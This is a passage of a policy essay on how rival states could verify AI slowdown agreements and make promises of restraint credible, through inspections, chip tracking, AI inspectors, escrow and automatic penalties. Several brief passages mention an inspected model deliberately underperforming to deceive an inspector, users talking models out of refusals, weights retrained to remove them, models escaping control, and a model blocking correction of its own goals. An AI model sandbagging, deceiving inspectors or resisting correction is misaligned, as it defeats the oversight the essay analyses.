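If both governments expect AI to shift power, they could agree to slow its development, but each would need to know that the other was complying. Verification lets each government detect a secret programme by the other, so the threat of a response can deter both from starting one.

Inspectors have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose A could secretly finish a banned AI system in six months, and B would need three months to respond, perhaps by restarting its own programme. B then has three months to catch A. If each monthly check has a 30 per cent chance of finding the violation, three checks have a 66 per cent chance. If faster research lets A finish in four months, B has time for only one useful check, and its chance of catching A falls to 30 per cent even though its inspectors are as good as before.

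Verification also cannot make A keep a promise once A is strong enough to ignore B's response. Even perfect inspections would then only show B that A was breaking its word.

### Inspections that help an attacker

States arm far more often than they agree not to. The obvious explanation is that they fear secret cheating, which inspections could help detect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom allow inspections.

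In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other tries to catch it. To put this in terms of A and B, suppose A's programme succeeds in any given month with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, B detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the deal is worth to A compared with having no deal, and G what a successful programme would be worth to A on the same basis. Leaving aside discounting and the programme's cost, A keeps the deal if

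(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λ × G

The left side is A's expected loss from cheating for a month, since the deal ends if A succeeds or B catches it. Suppose S equals this year's stake and G is three times as large. If the programme has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, B needs an 11 per cent chance of detecting it, and if the chance of success is 20 per cent, B needs a 50 per cent chance. Above about 33 per cent, even certain detection after a month comes too late to deter A, so B has to check more often.

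Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether A was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a deal would leave B no worse off militarily, because B would see A start to arm and could respond just as it would have without the deal.

But inspectors may also discover military weaknesses. In the original example, A has 0.60 of the stake and B has 0.40, while war is worth 0.25 to B. Suppose inspectors discover weaknesses in A's air defences, and this raises B's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.60. War is then worth 0.45 to B, so it would rather attack than keep its share. A could offer B more, but beyond some point A would do better to keep the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. No deal is possible if the access needed to catch cheating also reveals too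 much about a state's weaknesses.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection body.

The superpowers eventually avoided the trade-off for medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them in its own factories. American negotiators later devised a narrower check, in which a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides then signed a treaty in 1987.

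### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. They compare 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about other military and economic activity when the technology is widely used.

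| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restrict inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone. They expect AI to fall into it, so they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who studied a leading AI model and its data might learn about many military and commercial systems at once. Krawec (2026) takes a narrower approach in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examining the agency's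 tools one by one for lessons for AI inspectors.

A technology can leave the dead zone if governments make its military uses easier to recognise. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets. By the 1970s the armed forces kept their missiles in remote underground silos while space agencies launched from above ground, and agreements followed.

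In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel that would try to do the same for AI. Its members would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or stay on isolated networks, and would audit military systems for these features. They could refuse to supply military AI to states that did not comply, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

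A watermark would help B count the military systems A admits to having, but it would not show that A's unmarked systems were civilian. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a limited advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. So their proposal could help in the slow case described earlier, but not in the fast one.

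### Tracking chips and accounting for their use

Vaynman and Volpe assume that states can't check a model without exposing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. Both reports, published in July 2025, concentrate on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

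Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The state has no hidden data centres.
2. It is not using its known data centres for undeclared work.
3. It did its declared work in the way it described.
4. That work complied with the rules.

A cheat will look for the weakest check. If four checks have 90, 80, 70 and 30 per cent chances of detecting a violation, the system as a whole is only about 30 per cent reliable.

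Chip tracking is meant to find hidden data centres. Inspectors would follow a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction. If a state has diverted 1 per cent of its registered chips, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance falls to 26 per cent if it has diverted 0.1 per cent. These checks can't detect the diversion of chips that were never registered, including older ones that nobody has traced and any from a secret factory. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Tracking needs little new technology, but governments would have to find the millions of chips already in use.

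Compute accounting is meant to reveal undeclared work in known data centres. Sensors record how much power the chips draw, and inspectors compare this with what the declared work should have needed. Inspectors also rerun random parts of a declared training run on secure computers to see whether they get roughly the same result. A cheat could hide a project by faking records of a run that never took place, or by keeping the project within the margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin is 5,000 chips, enough for a project of the size that worries Baker and colleagues. They note that some of the tests needed to detect faked records do not exist yet.

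Inspectors could also attach devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. Devices close to the chips would capture the most data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. More distant ones would miss much of the traffic, and encryption could make the recordings useless unless the owner shared the key. Harack and colleagues think states might build and install monitoring hardware outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues stress that much research remains on how to interpret the recordings. Both could be right, since the hardware might be ready before anyone knew how to use it to detect clever cheating.

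### Chips that keep their own records

An AI chip could produce a signed record of the code and data it used to train a model. This record would give inspectors the clearest view of the chip's work, but they would have to trust the chip. The United States might have to accept a record signed by a Huawei chip, and China might have to accept one signed by an Nvidia chip.

Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But such features have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in this and related technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. A government with physical control of the chips would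 have far better opportunities to break these features than most hackers.

Engineers can't repair many of these flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect any new on-chip mechanism to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

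Evidence from people is the quickest kind to arrange. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and AI workers, rewards for reporting violations, and interviews in which liars might contradict each other. Intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other state's cooperation. Tampering with chips or sensors to defeat the technical checks also takes staff, who might reveal it.

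OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With a carefully chosen team of 20, the chance would be 18 per cent, and a state that watched the team closely could reduce it further.

This method will weaken as AI takes over research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government would try to remove that behaviour, but it would need people to do it, and one of them might reveal the attempt.

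### An inspector that reports only a verdict

An AI inspector could examine a rival's secrets and reveal nothing except whether the rival was complying. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as auditors because they can follow up suspicious findings, as a human would, and their owners can then erase their memory. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could house such an inspector:

1. While A's data centre is working, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them.
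2. A sends the actual model, code and data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, so A can't substitute a harmless model.
4. The inspector runs its tests, and only the verdict leaves the building.

A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit of information, so even 1,000 verdicts would be far too few to copy a model with billions of parameters. They could still reveal something important, such as whether a model can locate submarines, so the two states would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

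The missile sensor of the 1980s worked on the same principle. Coe and Vaynman note that a monitor that reports only compliance would in theory remove the trade-off they describe, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and secure. Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If that is right, AI might escape the dead zone even if its civilian and military uses remain hard to tell apart.

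The difficulty is trusting the inspector. B would worry that A had tampered with it, and A would worry that B had trained it to leak information or sabotage equipment. Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A short, fixed test program is easier to trust because both sides could examine it line by line, but it is easier to cheat. The model under inspection might also deceive the inspector by deliberately performing worse than it could.

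In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for inspection work. Capability now looks like a smaller obstacle than reliability, given how much of Anthropic's research AI already does. Even a capable inspector would be useless to both sides if one of them suspected it of disloyalty.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres do, but could after five years of serious effort. Even if that effort had begun at once, it would have taken until 2030. AI may have automated much of its own research by then, so the checks could come too late to control that change.

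### When small training runs are enough

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on computing power as an indirect way to limit capability, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write more direct rules. As algorithms improve, however, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability.

Suppose an agreement bans a model that takes 10,000 chips three months to train, and the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds every year. After two years a violator would need about 1,100 chips, and after three about 370. If inspectors can reliably detect only projects with at least 1,000 chips, the ban becomes unenforceable after about 25 months. If automated research made progress ten times faster, this would happen after about two and a half months.

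Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to divide training among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Satellites would then be less likely to spot a violation, though chip tracking and whistleblowers could still reveal one. Inspectors could lower the threshold for monitoring, but they would then have to cover many more ordinary businesses and eventually home computers.

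Baker and colleagues doubt that states could permanently stop any given capability from spreading. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could prepare defences before others caught up. Limits on chip production and on large algorithmic experiments might give governments more time, but with serious drawbacks.

Small violations may matter less for the balance of power than for safety. If A secretly trains a model on 1,000 chips while B has 100,000 idle chips that it could restart within weeks, A's lead may be short. But a dangerous model could still help terrorists or escape control, however many chips B has. A small violation could also shift the balance of power if A's model could quickly improve itself or disable B's computers.

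### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* identifies these tools as verification technologies, which would let the US and China slow down without having to trust each other. The letter doesn't set any limits for the tools to check. Funding for the research has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after a 2025 announcement.

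The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States or China. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits. Because outside tests can only show what a company's declared models do, they cannot rule out secret government models.

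Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has already considered what such oversight might check. Its brief, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

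The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the proposal could reach the two governments that matter most.

The United States and China have jointly backed the principle that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but compliance would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work, because the weapons are mobile and armed forces closely guard their details. The incident channel could be more useful, because either government could use it to ask about an ambiguous sensor reading or a missing shipment of chips before assuming the worst.

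Each government can also make later inspections safer without waiting for a treaty. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors checking chips would see little else.

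## Making promises of restraint credible

Inspections could show B how capable A's AI is, but not what A will do with it. Even if A's leaders have no wish to dominate anyone, they would find this hard to prove, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promises until it was strong enough to break them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask what the United States could do about this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. By restraint they mean choosing not to threaten a rival's survival even when that would be easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because giving up the option of conquest would lower the risk of a very destructive preventive war. American companies build the most advanced AI, but the government can buy their models, and a rival may not distinguish the companies from the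 government. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

### Why good behaviour today proves little

A promise that state A makes now has to hold when A is far stronger, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A's past conduct is weak evidence that it will keep the promise, because other states could still push back when A acted that way. A penalty that would hurt today may also matter little later. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine equal to a tenth of today's annual output would be a hundredth of the new output.

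A's intentions may also change, a difficulty called the type-shift problem. A's next president may want more than the current one, or the current one may grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible. No government has had power on this scale, so B has no precedent to judge by and may assume the worst.

B does not have to be certain of this to attack. Suppose B would lose 2 from a preventive war and 10 from domination by A. B attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10). Even if A completely convinced B that its present intentions were good, B would still attack if it saw a 25 per cent chance that they would change.

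### What an aggressive state would copy

In the models that Patell and Guest adapt from Fearon and Powell, A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. If A is restrained, it gains nothing by dominating B. Suppose that an aggressive A would gain 10 by doing so, and that either type would lose 2 in a war now.

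A sunk cost is one that A incurs immediately and never recovers. A restrained A would bear a cost of up to 2 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would bear up to 12, because it would avoid the war and also gain 10 later. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained A would accept, so B learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, come later whatever A does, and they fail for the same reason. Sunk costs can separate a determined state from a bluffer in an ordinary crisis because the bluffer has less to gain, but here the aggressive A, which B fears most, has more to gain than the restrained one.

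A state ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise, for example by making a public vow that voters and allies would hold it to. A reducible cost works like a deposit, which A pays first and recovers by keeping its promise. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but reduces a state's losses if it goes to war. Building one makes a threat to fight more believable, but to make a promise of restraint believable, A would need an investment that repaid it for keeping the peace.

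| Signal | Size | A's payoff if it keeps its promise | Aggressive A's payoff if it breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 1.5 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Installment cost | 1.5 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Tied hands | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Reducible cost | 12 | 0 | −2 |

Tied hands and reducible costs work by making domination unprofitable even for an aggressive A. B usually cannot learn from them which kind of A it faces, because both kinds would accept the terms. A penalty of 6 would not be enough, since an aggressive A could promise restraint, wait, and still gain 4. The exception is an aggressive A that would rather fight now than leave its future advantage unused. If the penalty were at least 12, that A would refuse to make the promise, so B could treat the promise as a sign of restraint.

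In Patell and Guest's model of changing intentions, a government that turns aggressive always dominates B. But a penalty of 12 would stop that government too, unless it valued domination at more than 12. A large enough penalty would therefore deal with both problems, though nobody knows how large it would have to be.

Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small a penalty. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other states could do little to a country that no longer needed them. A deposit avoids this weakness, but in the model A also loses its deposit if B attacks anyway, so A would want terms that returned the money in that case.

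### Laws, appointments and pledges

Congress could make a broken promise more damaging to a president by requiring consultation before any first strike. It would have to write the law to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill that covered only combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Covert action is another gap, because a president who cites extraordinary circumstances can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and later extend the secrecy.

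Presidents could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and open secret weapons programmes to more oversight. B could see the laws and appointments, but not whether the secret programmes complied. A later Congress could repeal the laws, and a later president could replace the officials. New rules for AI-derived weapons might even alarm B, which could take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

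Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but accepts that they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough. Mazarr sees the promises as a base for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Either government could break its pledge overnight, so each would be safer relying on the other's pledge if its own AI industry could survive an attack.

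### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

The stronger devices would make domination damaging to A or impossible, even if A's leaders later wanted it. Patell and Guest call them speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds assets until the owner meets agreed conditions. The United States could deposit money abroad that it would lose if it attacked a rival's sovereignty. But if the money were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could collect it and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could leave in another country indefinitely and still use remotely. They also consider historical artefacts, because AI would not make those more plentiful.

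B could count the chips abroad but would also need to know how many the United States had at home. Losing a tenth of its chips might not stop a government that expected to rule the world. The United States could undo the arrangement by building more chips at home or retaking the deposited ones by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, which would force the United States to strike two countries at once. The host might also seize the chips without good cause, so both sides would have to trust it.

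Active shields are weapons that can be used only for defence. For example, a missile might disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Checking for this is much simpler than deciding whether an enemy has attacked, because the missile's computer only has to calculate its position. Locks on nuclear weapons already stop individuals from firing them without authorisation, but they do not restrain the government that controls the codes.

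A could remove the shield's limits or build other weapons without them. B would have to inspect most of A's arsenal to rule this out, which would run into the transparency–security trade-off. If the shield were designed to unlock after an attack, A might fake an attack on itself to free its weapons, while B might hide a real one to keep them locked.

A could share its defences with B, so that B's safety depended less on A's promises. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. B would also worry about hidden flaws in anything A supplied, and A would worry that B might study the system to find a way past it.

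Automatic degradation would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to do so. A switch might cut the power to A's military data centres if sensors detected that A had attacked. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. Once a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

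An enemy could forge evidence of an American attack to switch off American systems just before launching its own attack. A false alarm could also switch them off. If the chance of one is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 18 per cent. A could disconnect the switch or build new data centres without one, and B could detect this only with access to some of A's most secret sites. Patell and Guest suggest that building an exempt system could trigger the penalty, but B would still have to discover the system.

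### Limits inside chips and models

Engineers could design chips that block AI systems with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. As with chips that keep their own records, A might tamper with the hardware and B would have to trust the design. Even if the limits held, they might not be enough, because an AI system with no obvious military skills could still speed up the research that leads to new weapons.

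Developers could also train AI to respect treaties. They already write model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, and could include the UN Charter's principles of sovereignty in them. If every American model reliably refused to help with conquest, the US government could not use its AI for that purpose.

No one yet knows how to make refusals that reliable. Users often persuade models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The American government or a developer could therefore break the promise. B would have to confirm that the model refused, that nobody had altered it since, and that the United States was not hiding another advanced model.

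The promise would also have to hold when AI models help build their successors. A model could refuse to help build any new model that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this might stop developers from correcting a model whose goals turned out to be wrong, and that a government could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

Rules that a government could remove might still be useful. If changing the specification required a public procedure, and auditors recorded who had access to unrestricted models, a government planning an attack would have to involve more people or break its own rules. Either could give B some warning, though the warning would help only if B still had time to respond.

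### Making the shift slower or smaller

B would need less reassurance if it expected to lose less power. In the earlier three-year example, B's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3, and B attacked because fighting was worth 5.94 to it and peace at most 5.80. If the same fall took four years, peace would be worth up to 6.27 and a deal would be possible.

Sharing AI could have a similar effect. If A shared enough for B's chance to fall only to 0.4 over the three years, peace would be worth up to 6.54. A could not take back a model that B had already copied, and B could test the model, though it might miss hidden sabotage. But A could withhold the next model, so sharing one might preserve the balance for only a few months. Sharing would also put dangerous abilities in more hands and might help B overtake A. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours preserving a balance of AI capabilities. This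 would prevent a decisive advantage from arising at all, and Patell and Guest treat it as an alternative to restraint.

A could instead give B something now that would keep its value after the shift. In the three-year example, B would need to keep only about 2 per cent more of the stake in each later year to prefer peace. But it is hard to find something that a much stronger A could not take back, and money and territory might not qualify.

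A secure second strike for B may come closest to making A's promise of restraint credible, because it protects B whatever A later wants. A could preserve B's ability to retaliate by giving up weapons designed to destroy B's nuclear forces and defences designed to stop a retaliatory strike. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. B could watch for large missile defences, but it might not notice a secret intrusion into its command system.

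### What pacing would do to the balance

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly to give safety work time to catch up. He thought this was possible without sacrificing the American lead. Under his proposal, AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

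The essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

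The bargaining model partly supports this objection. Stretching the fall in B's chance from three years to four made a deal possible. But if chip controls also made the fall larger, so that B's chance ended at 0.2 instead of 0.3, peace would be worth at most 5.59 and B would still attack. A slowdown reassures China only if it does not also leave China much weaker.

One reason Amodei wants a lead is to have time for safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed spending six months of a two-year lead on it, which a country only three months ahead could not do without falling behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader can also be more cautious when its rival is far behind. But a larger lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down, also gives China more to fear. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead,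 but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

Commentators disagree about what would happen if only American companies slowed down. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that China would benefit, while *America First* speculates that the United States could keep its lead. Suppose China is seven months behind and progressing as fast as the United States. If American progress halves and Chinese progress doesn't slow, China catches up in 14 months. But if Chinese companies depend heavily on learning from American models, they slow down too and the gap may last.

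Voluntary steps have been small so far. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, nearly half of the three-month American lead that Raschka measured. But it applies only to Anthropic, so its American competitors can continue training.

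*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety but would keep the export controls. His proposals for American law include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

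China would have little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had invited in. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say the industry has not agreed on what counts as paced development. A company could also abandon a voluntary limit as soon as a competitor did.

Neither government has embraced the idea. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, though Leicht and Singer think Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. In early October Donald Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026).

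### How much reassurance is enough

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest quote this passage and largely agree with it in the hardest case, in which B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage and that A wants to use it. But they argue that real governments will be less certain. B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it to destroy B's sovereignty.

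Suppose B puts a 70 per cent chance on each of these three conditions, assuming the earlier ones hold. B then estimates the chance of domination at about 34 per cent, well above the 20 per cent at which it attacks. To prevent an attack, A has to reduce B's estimate for the third condition from 70 to about 40 per cent, or to 20 per cent if B is certain of the first two. If B expects to catch up, it may need reassurance for only a few years.

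Partial reassurance is more plausible if superintelligence develops as Mazarr expects, in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one state can impose its will. B could then watch how A used its early advantages while B was still able to respond. But a patient, aggressive A would behave well until the last step, so a long record of restraint would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

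Reassurance can also backfire by making the danger seem more real. Suppose B sees a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it and an 80 per cent chance that A would then use it. The combined chance is about 19 per cent, which is too low for B to attack. If A's elaborate promises lower the chance B puts on A using the advantage to 60 per cent, but raise the chance B puts on one being possible to 60 per cent, the combined chance rises to nearly 22 per cent and B attacks.

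The more B would lose by attacking, the less reassurance it needs. If stopping A meant a nuclear war in which B lost 6, B would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 60 per cent, and modest measures could be enough. If B could stop A with a cyberattack and lose only 0.5, the threshold would be 5 per cent. Partial reassurance is therefore more likely to prevent open war than to prevent sabotage.
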